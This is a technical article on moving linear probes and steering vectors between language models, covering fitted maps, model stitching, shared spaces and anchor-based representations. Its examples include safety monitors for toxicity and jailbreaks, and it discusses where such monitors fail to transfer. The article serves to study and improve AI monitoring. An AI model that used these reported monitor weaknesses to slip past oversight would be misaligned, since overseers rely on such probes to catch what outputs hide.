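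In what Lee and Kondor call the probe-visible quotient, two activations are the same point whenever every probe in the bank gives them the same scores. Suppose that each probe in A's bank, and each weighted sum of those probes, has a counterpart in B's bank with the same score on every input, and vice versa. Then a unique invertible linear map connects the two quotients, even if the models have different widths and their activations differ in every other respect.

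This result relaxes the requirement that outputs be identical, but it assumes that B has linear probes whose scores match A's, which is much of what a user wants to find out. It is more useful as a guide to what to align. Lee and Kondor compute a few coordinates that span the bank's weight vectors, then fit a linear map from the studied model's activations to only those coordinates.

For a probe in the bank, mapping to the quotient gives exactly the same reading as mapping to the full reference space. This is because the fitting method, ridge regression, predicts each output separately, and its prediction for a weighted sum of outputs is the same weighted sum of its individual predictions. The measured AUROCs are also identical. The quotient therefore saves computation but doesn't improve accuracy. It is also useful as a warning about probes outside the bank.

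### Moving eleven probes from Qwen to Mistral

To test transfer between separately trained models, Lee and Kondor trained 11 linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five detect toxicity, jailbreaking, harmful content, positive or negative sentiment, and text that breaks moderation rules. The other six detect categories of harm in BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled questions and answers. All 11 read the last token at three quarters of the model's depth. The studied models were three other Qwen models and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has a width of 4,096. The paired activations came from about 21,000 different texts in the training sets of 16 properties. The fit used no labels, and labels from the test sets were used only to measure the result.

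As a control, Lee and Kondor repeated the procedure on a network with Qwen's design but random weights. They also trained a text-only baseline using labels but no activations. Its only inputs are the words and word pairs that appear in a text.

| Property | Original probe on Qwen-7B | Mapped, Qwen-3B | Mapped, Mistral-7B | Mapped, untrained network | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
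| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.903 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.981 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 | not measured |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.834 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.874 |

On Mistral, four of the five probes lost at most 0.07. Probes moved unchanged between Llama and Mistral models had scored at about chance, so most of this performance must come from the map. The untrained network scored low, which shows that the map alone does not produce the readings. For toxicity and sentiment, probes transferred without labels matched or beat probes trained from scratch on 500 labelled examples from the studied model.

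The jailbreaking probe fell from 0.974 to 0.669, and a simple word count did far better. The test favors this baseline because every jailbreak in it contained at least one of the 50 words most typical of jailbreaks. Lee and Kondor therefore built a second test in which positive and negative examples have similar vocabularies, and ran it on Qwen-3B. For toxicity, the baseline dropped to 0.706 while the mapped probe still scored 0.852. For jailbreaking, the baseline still scored higher than the mapped probe, 0.828 to 0.778. The mapped probe clearly beat the baseline on both tests only for sentiment.

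Lee and Kondor also used the transferred bank to influence the models' answers. Each model generated eight answers to every prompt, and they kept one based on the bank's score. On Mistral the share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer fell from 73.8 to 58.4 per cent, and on Qwen-3B from 39.5 to 19.8 per cent. Of the selected answers to harmless prompts, 5 to 6 per cent were refusals.

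Which probes transferred depended on the texts used to fit the map. When Lee and Kondor fitted it only on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the sentiment probe transferred but the safety probes did not. Haxby and colleagues found the same coverage problem with brain scans.

For properties outside the bank, Lee and Kondor propose a check that needs no labels from the studied model, called the in-span fraction. This is the share of a probe's squared length that lies in the span of the bank's weight vectors. It is 1 for a probe in the bank and 0 for a probe perpendicular to every vector in the bank. They built a bank of eight probes, left out three others, and moved those three to Mistral by both routes.

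| Property left out of the bank | In-span fraction | AUROC through the quotient | AUROC through the full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.020 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Any harmful content | 0.124 | 0.719 | 0.768 |

Lee and Kondor consider the quotient's lower scores an advantage because, unlike the full map's scores, they show that the bank does not support these probes. In a larger test with 21 properties, they called a probe a "silent failure" if its in-span fraction was below 0.05 but it still reached 0.75 through the full map on all three studied models. They found five silent failures with the 11-probe bank and eight with a five-probe bank.

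The labelled tests show that the probes worked, so "failure" is an odd word here. The full map carried the privacy probe over well, and the quotient did worse because it had discarded nearly all of the probe's weight vector. The in-span fraction depends only on the reference model, so it cannot detect a difference in the studied model. The jailbreaking probe was in the bank, with an in-span fraction of 1, and still had the worst result of the main experiment. A low fraction shows that the bank is a poor stand-in for a probe, but a high one is no evidence that the mapped reading is accurate.

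### How far the theorem reaches

Qwen and Mistral do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They have different tokenisers, so they do not score the same list of tokens, and their scores cannot be compared row by row. Even with the same vocabulary, their different widths (3,584 and 4,096) would rule out identical scores. If a model's activations span its space and its readout has full rank, the table of its scores for all inputs and tokens has a rank equal to the model's width, so the two tables would have different ranks.

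For models of equal width whose scores nearly agree, Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the two models' score lists, and let σ be the smallest singular value of A's readout, which is the smallest factor by which the readout stretches any direction. Then there is a linear map from B's activations to A's whose root-mean-square error is at most

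ε / σ

Recovering an activation from its scores means undoing the readout, which magnifies an error by up to 1/σ. If the readout shrinks some direction a thousandfold, two activations can lie 100 apart along it while their scores differ by only 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weakest for directions that hardly affect the next token. This is a limitation for monitoring, because a probe is most valuable when it detects something the output does not show.

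The core of the theorem predates Lee and Kondor's work. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), Roeder, Metz and Kingma showed that for a large family of models, including many for text, images and audio, the outputs determine the learned representation up to a linear change of coordinates, a property statisticians call identifiability. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that this result relates two learned representations to each other but not to the true factors behind the data, so two linearly related models could represent the world equally badly.

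Exact identifiability does not ensure that nearly equal models have nearly equivalent representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities, so unlikely outcomes contribute little. If one image classifier gives a picture 0.998 for "cat", 0.0019 for "dog" and 0.0001 for "truck", and another swaps the last two figures, the KL divergence is only 0.005. Yet the log-probabilities of "dog" and "truck" each differ by 2.9, and these logarithms constrain the activations.

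Nielsen and colleagues construct two models with nearly identical outputs but almost no linear relationship between their representations. In the first model, each input's activation lies closest to the readout row of its correct label. To make the second, they shuffle the rows among the labels and move each group of activations along with its label. Every input keeps the same top label, but labels that were neighbours in one model are far apart in the other, and for some shuffles no linear map connects the two. Lengthening the readout rows makes both models more confident in the top label without changing the activations. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly equivalent representations and 0 for linearly unrelated ones, stayed at about 0.001.

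This does not contradict Lee and Kondor's approximate theorem, which measures the difference in raw scores. In the construction, ε and σ grow in proportion as the rows lengthen, so the bound never tightens. But training rewards a language model for giving high probability to the tokens that follow, and only weakly constrains the exact scores of implausible ones. Two models can therefore perform equally well without coming close to meeting the theorem's condition.

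It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same classifier repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Two of the resulting models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. However, the KL divergence between these models was 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal even though they performed about equally well. Both models also had to arrange the ten categories in only two dimensions, a restriction that no language model faces. In a separate test on artificial data, networks with wider hidden layers learned more similar representations. The broader claim that models in general converge as they improve is disputed.

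Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between output distributions that, when small enough, does guarantee similar representations. It compares how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, including unlikely labels. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε for representations of width d. At a width of 4,096, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0001. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 models, which have a width of 2, was 1.55, too large for the bound to be informative.

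All of these results concern the last layer, but most probes read earlier ones. Earlier activations pass through more nonlinear layers before they affect the scores, so two models could arrange them quite differently and still agree on the scores. Nielsen and colleagues call the identifiability of intermediate layers an open problem. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, cover these layers for hybrids like those of Lenc and Vedaldi. They bound a hybrid's extra error by how similar the two representations already are, but the bound doesn't explain why the representations should be similar.

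Lee and Kondor's measurements suggest that linear maps also work where the theorem gives no guarantee. They compared layers at four depths in each model, averaging the AUROC over the five main properties. With the probes on Qwen's last layer, the average was 0.923 when the map started from Mistral's last layer and 0.905 when it started a quarter of the way through Mistral. The choice of Qwen layer mattered much more. With the probes a quarter of the way through Qwen, the average never exceeded 0.63.

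## Fitting a map into the reference space

Where no theorem guarantees a linear relation, a user has to fit a map to data and measure how good it is. Fitting needs no labels, but the user still has to choose which layers to connect, which texts to run through both models and how flexible to make the map. These choices determine which direction in the studied model the fixed probe reads.

### Collecting pairs and checking the fit

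The fixed probe determines the reference layer, so the user only has to pick a layer of the studied model, often one at the same relative depth. The user then runs the same texts through both models. Each text, or each token, gives a pair of activations, h from the studied model and r from the reference model. The user fits M and b on most of the pairs so that M h + b is close to r, and measures the error on the remaining pairs. For new inputs, the user applies the probe to the mapped activations.

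If the models share a tokeniser, their tokens pair up by position. For models with different tokenisers, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, paired each token of one model with the first token of the other that ends at the same character or later. This gave about 1.55 million pairs from 4,000 exam questions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* avoids the problem by using only the last token of each text. Its maps between three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) were fitted on 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half.

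The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variance in r that the map predicts on texts not used to fit it. In that study, R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on new Wikipedia sentences but, because of the coverage problem, only 0.13 to 0.47 on the true and false answers and customer reviews that the probes were applied to.

Including a few texts from the task when fitting a map can make a fixed classifier much more accurate on the mapped vectors. Gorbett and Jana tested this with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and a fixed classifier that sorts encyclopaedia entries by topic. The classifier was right about 99 per cent of the time on its own model. When it was applied to another model through a map fitted on general Wikipedia text and film reviews, it was right 54, 67 and 80 per cent of the time for three pairs of models. Adding 64 of the entries to the fitting texts raised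 these figures to 89, 91 and 94 per cent. The gain was less reliable on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it ranged from 1 to 13 points.

### Least squares, ridge and Procrustes

Let h̄ and r̄ be the average activations over the fitting pairs, and let

C_hh = Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ  and  C_rh = Σ (r − r̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

C_hh records how the studied model's activations vary together, and C_rh how the reference activations vary with them. Ordinary least squares picks the M and b that minimise the total squared error Σ |r − M h − b|². The solution is

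M = C_rh C_hh⁻¹  and  b = r̄ − M h̄

If an exact linear relation exists and the texts' activations vary in every direction, least squares recovers it, including any stretching. Otherwise it gives the best linear prediction of r, which varies less than r itself. On the fitting texts, the variance of the mapped activations is R² times that of the real ones. At an R² of 0.5, their standard deviation is only 71 per cent as large, so a threshold set on real reference activations may be wrong for mapped ones even if the probe still ranks them well.

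C_hh has an inverse only if there are more pairs than dimensions. With 1,000 texts and a width of 4,096, infinitely many maps fit the pairs perfectly, and most of them are useless on new texts. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty α on the squared size of M's entries, which gives

M = C_rh (C_hh + αI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the fitting texts have total squared variation e along one principal direction of the studied model's activations. Ridge then multiplies the least-squares coefficients for that direction by e/(e + α). With α = 100, a direction with e = 1,000 keeps 91 per cent of its weight, and one with e = 10 keeps 9 per cent. Users choose α by the error on held-out texts. The difference between harmful and harmless requests may hardly show up in encyclopaedia sentences, and in that case ridge suppresses it along with the noise.

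Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It minimises the same error, after subtracting the averages, over matrices Q with QᵀQ = I. The singular value decomposition writes C_rh as U S Vᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S only stretches. Procrustes drops the stretching:

Q = U Vᵀ

Q preserves every distance and angle when it maps into a space of equal or greater width, but it has to discard some directions when it maps into a narrower one. Because Q cannot stretch the space, it is less likely to fit noise, but it also misses real stretching, and even two models with identical outputs can differ by a stretch. Q doesn't correct differences in scale either. At the layers that *Do Probing and Steering* compares, an activation has a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so a threshold set on one model would be meaningless on another.

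### The mapped reading as a linear probe

All three methods produce a linear map, so the user can convert the fixed probe to weights Mᵀw on the studied model, as noted earlier. The conversion works because the part of the score that depends on h, w · (M h), can be regrouped:

Σᵢ wᵢ (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ hⱼ) = Σⱼ (Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ wᵢ) hⱼ

The bracket on the right is entry j of Mᵀw, so the sum equals (Mᵀw) · h. The offsets only add a constant.

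For example, let M have the rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), let w = (2, 1), and let b and c be zero. An activation h = (1, 3, 1) maps to (3, 2), which the probe scores at 8. The converted weights Mᵀw are (2, 1, 3), and their dot product with h is also 2 + 3 + 3 = 8.

A mapped reading is therefore a linear probe on the studied model, with a direction chosen without that model's labels. It can't separate the classes better than the best linear probe trained directly on the studied model. A good score shows that the property can be read linearly from the studied model's activations. A poor score doesn't rule this out, because the map may have produced the wrong direction.

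For ridge, the formulas show where the direction comes from. Transposing M gives

Mᵀw = (C_hh + αI)⁻¹ Σ (h − h̄) (w · (r − r̄))

This is the solution of a ridge regression that predicts the reference probe's score from the studied model's activation. Fitting the map and then applying the probe therefore amounts to training a new linear probe, using the reference probe's scores on the fitting texts instead of human labels. This makes the choice of texts very important. If none of them is harmful, a harmfulness probe's scores still vary for other reasons, and the new probe learns to predict that variation.

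Maps fitted on neutral texts still work better than this suggests. *Do Probing and Steering* moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between its three models in both directions, twelve cases in all. The moved probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the amount by which the native probes' AUROC exceeded 0.5. For example, a native AUROC of 0.97 would become about 0.90 if the moved probe kept 85 per cent. The probes kept less of the separation d, 65 to 79 per cent. For truthfulness, the probes worked this well even though the maps predicted only 13 to 26 per cent of the variance on the relevant texts. This is possible because R² averages over thousands of directions and a probe uses only one of them.

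### Moving a steering direction

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make its answers more truthful. Researchers often use a probe's direction as the steering vector, but probe directions and steering vectors are mapped between models by different rules.

A steering vector δ is a displacement in the reference space, so it needs a map in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the studied one. If that map sends r to N r + a, then r + δ goes to N r + N δ + a. The offset a cancels, so the displacement in the studied model is N δ. The probe w becomes Mᵀw instead. The two conversions agree for a rotation, where N is the transpose of M, but not when the map stretches coordinates. For example, if a reference activation (x, y) appears in the studied model as (10x, y), a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give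 the same score, while a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), which is 79 degrees from the converted probe.

Using the wrong rule can ruin a probe. With Gemma as the studied model, probes moved by the steering rule kept at most 17 per cent of the above-chance AUROC, and one fell slightly below chance. With the correct rule, they kept 86 to 91 per cent. Procrustes, for which the two rules are the same, did about as well as ridge in ten of the twelve cases, but clearly worse for the two sentiment probes moved to Gemma, which kept 57 and 76 per cent.

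Even within one model, the best direction for reading a property is not the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering* compares directions of the form

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average activations and Σ_W describes the variation within each class. A small λ turns the direction away from coordinates that vary a lot for irrelevant reasons, and a very large λ leaves just Δμ. The comparison holds the side effects on neutral text constant, so no direction wins merely by disturbing the model more. Probes worked best at a moderate λ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, whereas steering worked best closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the direction at the λ near which probing peaks had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of Δμ. In Gemma, Δμ hardly separated true from false answers, with an AUROC of 0.60, but still steered the model.

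Steering vectors also lost more than probes did when moved. The moved Δμ had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the studied model's own Δμ. In 11 of the 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept. The comparison is rough because the probes were measured by AUROC, which is a different quantity from a steering effect. If d replaces AUROC, the count falls to 9 of 12. All twelve cases also come from the same three models. Still, a moved probe that detects a property well may be of little use for controlling it.

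### Reading a large model through a small one

A small, well-studied model would be a convenient reference for larger ones, particularly within one family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested this on three pairs of models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. The models in each pair share a tokeniser and were developed as a family, so they are easier to match than Llama and Gemma.

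Chen and colleagues fitted two maps at once, an "up" map from the small model A to the large model B and a "down" map from B to A. For a token with activations h_A and h_B, the loss is

|up(h_A) − h_B|² + |down(h_B) − h_A|² + α |down(up(h_A)) − h_A|² + α |up(down(h_B)) − h_B|²

with each term averaged over the entries of the activation. The first two terms ask each map to predict the other model's activations. The terms with α ask the maps to undo each other, which they can't do perfectly when the widths differ.

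To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran one model up to the point where the two were joined, mapped its activations, and used the other model's remaining layers to predict the next token. The table gives the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true next token. A rise of 0.69 means this probability typically halves.

| Models and layers joined | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small, then large | Large, then small | Large, mapped down and up again |
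|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m (3) and 160m (4) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small (6) and medium (10) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B (20) and 9B (33) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe the hybrids as close to the originals, which is fair for GPT-2. But when Pythia-70m or Gemma-2-2B supplied the first layers for a larger model in its family, the typical probability of the right token fell by more than half. No hybrid did better than the small model alone. The last column is more encouraging, because the large model's activations lost little when they were mapped into the narrower space and back. This does not prove that the small model represents the same things, since the α terms reward the down map for keeping whatever helps rebuild h_B, including information that the small model's own activations may lack.

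A fixed probe needs only the down map. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70m and applied them, without retraining, to activations mapped from Pythia-160m. These probes' average accuracy over eight classification tasks was similar to that of probes trained on Pythia-160m itself.

A narrow reference still limits which properties a converted probe can detect. Pythia-70m has width 512 and Pythia-160m has width 768, so the down map M sends at least 256 independent directions to zero. Every converted probe has the form Mᵀw, and these vectors span at most 512 dimensions. If the larger model represents a property only in the remaining directions, no probe trained on the small model can detect it, however good the training data. The map may also discard a property that the small model doesn't represent, because it is fitted to predict the small model's activations and keeps what helps with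 that prediction. This can happen even with a reference wide enough to avoid the limit on dimensions.

Chen and colleagues converted whole feature dictionaries (sparse autoencoders) from the small models to the large ones by mapping activations down, applying the dictionary and mapping the result back up. The converted dictionaries beat random ones but were clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the large model, partly because they could only detect and write features within a subspace as wide as the small model. They were a useful starting point for further training, which on Pythia reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch, including the computation for the maps.

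Some features transferred better than others. For GPT-2, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the grammar but change the content. They called a feature structural if it responded to every version of a sentence and semantic if it responded to only some. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. The larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. Most safety probes also detect meaning, so the successful transfer of one probe is only weak evidence that another will transfer.

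### Which layers to join

Matching layers by relative depth is simple but somewhat arbitrary. Chen and colleagues instead took a layer in the small model and paired it with the layer in the large model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. For Pythia, this paired a layer halfway through the small model with one a third of the way through the large model.

A map can also draw on several layers. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, a small network predicts each reference layer from a weighted mixture of all the studied model's layers, with weights that depend on the input. The mixture passes through a linear map and a small nonlinear network, both shared by all layers. The researchers trained maps on about 1,000 conversations for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The learned weights roughly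 followed relative depth, but each reference layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers, and keeping only the layer with the largest weight made the predictions worse.

The table shows the AUROC of the hallucination probes described earlier. "Same depth, nonlinear" uses the new method's feature map but pairs layers by relative depth.

| Map | Similar sizes | Larger model read through smaller | Smaller model read through larger |
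|---|---|---|---|
| Layer mixture | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Same depth, nonlinear | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Same depth, linear | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |

Mixing layers raised scores by 0.03 to 0.04 in two of the columns. With the smaller reference, the gain was 0.004, which is within the variation between training runs. None of the scores is high. Without native probes for comparison, it is unclear whether the maps lost the signal or the property is hard to read even without a map. The identity above also does not hold for the nonlinear map, because a linear probe applied after it is no longer a linear probe on the studied model. Part of the reading may therefore depend on computation that the map performs.

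Gorbett and Jana reached a much more negative conclusion about middle layers. They judged maps by the text they produced. One model processed the prompt, a ridge map carried its activation into a second model's space, and the second model's readout chose the next token. At the last layer, this worked for some pairs. Of 100 multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70 correctly on its own and 68 through Llama-3-8B's readout. Capable models kept their ability when decoded by a weaker model's readout, but weaker models did not keep theirs when decoded by a more capable one's. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 42 correct to 28 with Qwen's readout.

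When Gorbett and Jana joined Qwen and Llama a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through their layers, accuracy was zero in both directions and the output was fragments of rare words. They conclude that the models are linearly compatible only in the last one or two layers, and that this reflects a similar output format rather than shared reasoning.

But probes that read from middle layers do transfer, and the two findings are compatible because the tests differ. Gorbett and Jana, as they describe their method, send the mapped activation straight to the readout. A map from the middle of Qwen to the middle of Llama can at best reproduce Llama's mid-layer activation, which Llama would normally process further before reading out a token, so even a perfect map could give nonsense. Chen and colleagues ran the receiving model's remaining layers and got usable predictions when the models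 were joined near the middle. A fairer control would send Llama's own mid-layer activations straight to its readout.

Gorbett and Jana also say that their mid-layer maps fit the training pairs to machine precision, which would make the failure striking. But this more likely describes how accurately the computer solved the equations than how closely the mapped activations matched the real ones. An exact match is very unlikely because the map has only a few thousand inputs and was fitted to 1.55 million pairs. For another pair of models, they report a test error of about 0.86.

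Generating text is a harder test than probing because the readout uses tens of thousands of directions at once, and a single wrong token can derail what follows. A probe needs one direction and only has to rank inputs. Text generation also depends on the tokenisers. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the share of tokens that matched exactly correlated at 0.90 with text quality. Mapping Qwen3-4B into Gemma-3-12B gave a quality score of 1.7 out of 10, but probes moved between Gemma-3-12B and a different Qwen model in the other study kept 88 to 91 per cent of their above-chance AUROC.

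### Maps trained on a task

The maps so far were fitted to reproduce the reference activations. Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching layer was instead trained to make the hybrid network classify images correctly. Later work casts doubt on whether the hybrid's accuracy measures how similar the two representations are.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image classifiers and used a stitching layer to join every block of each network to every block of every other. Accuracy was high whenever the block supplying the activations came later in its network than the receiving block did in its own, even if the two were far apart. The researchers had expected a block to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. Stitches to or from untrained networks mostly failed, so the stitching layer was not powerful enough to solve the task by itself.

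Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Later layers may retain everything the receiver needs to classify an image, which is only information about its class. Alternatively, the stitching layer may "hack" the receiver by feeding it activations unlike any it normally gets, which happen to produce the right answer. To test this, they compared the outputs of task-trained stitches with the activations the receiver would normally get. The gap was usually larger than for stitches trained to match those activations, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than they had predicted, so they left the question open.

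Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for hacking. They joined layers of a network to other layers of the same network and checked which source layer gave the best accuracy for each receiving layer. The best source should be the receiving layer itself, since its activations already have the expected form. They trained ten copies each of a ResNet and a small vision transformer, and compared stitches trained on the task with "direct matching", a least-squares fit to the expected activations.

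| Stitching layer | Layer matched to itself: ResNet | Layer matched to itself: transformer | Counterpart found in another copy: ResNet | Counterpart found in another copy: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |

The task-trained stitches started from the direct-matching solution, so the training led them away from the correct answer. Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to recognise activations that are abnormal for a given layer. They conclude that task training tends to produce such activations and that direct matching avoids this. But direct matching was not much better at finding counterparts between transformers. Ranking layers by matching error instead of accuracy found 93 per cent of the counterparts in ResNets but only 25 per cent in transformers. This is another reason not to put much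 weight on exact layer pairings.

For a fixed linear probe, the case against training on the task is even simpler. Suppose a user has labels for the studied model and trains the map so that the fixed probe gives the right answers. Let v be any direction in the studied model, and choose

M = w vᵀ / (w · w)

Then Mᵀw = v. The map can turn the fixed probe into any linear probe, so this procedure trains a native probe indirectly. The result would be equally good if w were random, so it is no evidence about whether the two models represent the property alike.

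Matching activations counts errors in every direction equally, so directions with large variance dominate the fit even if neither the probe nor the model uses them. One could also penalise errors that appear after the reference model's next few layers have processed the mapped activation. This would emphasise differences that affect the reference model's computation, and it would still require no labels for the property.

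### One reference model or a space built from several

When one model is the reference, every other model has to fit into its coordinates. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a common space from five small language models. Four are transformers from different developers, and the fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model.

Their method, generalised Procrustes analysis, first reduces each model's activations to the same number of dimensions by keeping the directions of greatest variance. It then looks for one rotation R_m per model that minimises

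Σ |R_m x_m − g|²  with  g = the average of R_m x_m over the models

where x_m is model m's reduced activation for a text, and the sum runs over models and texts. The procedure rotates every model towards the current average, recomputes the average and repeats until the error stops falling.

Gabriel and colleagues tested the shared space by retrieval. They took one model's activation for a held-out text and found the nearest of another model's activations for 32 texts. At the final layer, the nearest activation came from the same text 91 and 93 per cent of the time on two sets of inputs, compared with 82 and 85 per cent for separate least-squares maps between each pair of models. In the middle layers, the separate maps did better, at 56 to 67 per cent compared with 26 to 40 per cent for the shared space.

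The shared space's advantage at the final layer may come from its restricted maps rather than from using five models. The separate maps had up to four million free entries, fitted without a penalty on 128 texts, so they were prone to fitting noise. The shared space allowed only rotations of at most 100 dimensions. Fitting a Procrustes map between each pair of models would show how much of the gain comes from that restriction. The weak result in the middle layers suggests that rotations are too rigid there.

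A shared space is also limited by the range of text used to fit it. With a space fitted on eight kinds of English text, retrieval from pools of ten was correct 90 per cent of the time for commands and lists, but only 30 per cent for mathematical expressions. When Gabriel and colleagues added source code and foreign-language text to the fit, retrieval accuracy for these two kinds of text rose from 45 to 84 per cent, while accuracy on the original categories fell by 2 points.

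They also tested whether a question's position in the shared space predicted whether a model would answer it correctly. For one model, Pythia, nearby questions had the same outcome 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly, so separating arithmetic from factual questions was enough to produce high agreement. Among factual questions alone, agreement was 83 per cent, compared with 77 per cent by chance, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

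Crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, also learn from several models at once. They describe the models' activations with one list of features and give each feature a separate direction in every model. They can therefore represent features that only one model uses, which averaging tends to blur. But the error rate of a feature found this way is unknown until someone checks the feature against labels.

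A shared space avoids dependence on one model's gaps and quirks, but it loses much of what makes a reference trustworthy. No network produces the average activations, so a probe tested on one model has to be tested again in the new space. Adding a sixth model and refitting would also change the average, and therefore the inputs to every existing probe. The user can prevent this by freezing the average and rotating each new model's activations towards it, but this makes the shared space a fixed reference too.

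## Describing each input by its similarity to shared examples

A fitted map can contain millions of coefficients, and each new model studied needs its own map. Comparing inputs with shared examples avoids this fitting. Every model processes the same list of examples, called anchors. The user then describes each new input by how similar its activation is to each anchor's activation in the same model. The description has one number per anchor, whatever the model's width, so a user can apply a probe trained on one model's descriptions directly to another's.

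### Angles to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, call such a description a relative representation. One way to measure similarity is the angle between two activations u and v:

θ(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (|u| |v|) )

Here |u| is the length of u, and the fraction in the brackets is the cosine similarity, which Moschella and colleagues use directly. With anchors a₁ to aₖ, an input x becomes the list

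θ(h(x), h(a₁)), …, θ(h(x), h(aₖ))

Both activations in each comparison come from the same model, so two models' widths need not match.

For example, suppose model A represents three anchors as (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 2), and a new input as (2, 1). The dot product of the input with the second anchor is 3, and the two vectors have lengths √5 and √2, so the cosine is 3/√10 ≈ 0.949 and the angle is 18.4 degrees. Model B has the same points rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. The table compares both models with three other versions of A.

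| Model | Input | Anchors | Angles to the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 2) | 26.6°, 18.4°, 90.0° |
| B (A rotated by 90°) | (−1, 2) | (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−2, −1) | 26.6°, 18.4°, 90.0° |
| A multiplied by 40 | (80, 40) | (40, 0), (40, 40), (−40, 80) | 26.6°, 18.4°, 90.0° |
| A with the first coordinate tripled | (6, 1) | (3, 0), (3, 1), (−3, 2) | 9.5°, 9.0°, 136.8° |
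| A shifted by (3, 0) | (5, 1) | (4, 0), (4, 1), (2, 2) | 11.3°, 2.7°, 33.7° |

Rotating the space or scaling it uniformly does not change the list of angles, so the large differences in activation length between Llama, Qwen and Gemma no longer matter. Shifts and uneven stretching do change the list. Subtracting each model's average activation removes a shift, and Moschella and colleagues note that many networks already centre their activations. Uneven stretching is harder to handle, since two models with identical outputs can still differ by a stretch that a least-squares map would correct for but a list of angles does not.

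The method therefore relies on separately trained models having similar angles, which has to be tested by experiment. Moschella and colleagues tested it on FastText and Word2Vec, two collections of word vectors trained on different text. Across about 20,000 words, the average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 after they described every word by its similarity to 300 randomly chosen words. A word's closest match in the other collection was usually the word itself, but the fine structure agreed less well, with only about half of a word's ten nearest neighbours shared between the two collections.

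A linear probe on cosine similarities is closely related to an ordinary linear probe. If it gives anchor j the weight βⱼ, its score is

Σ βⱼ (aⱼ · h) / (|aⱼ| |h|) = (Σ βⱼ aⱼ / |aⱼ|) · h / |h|

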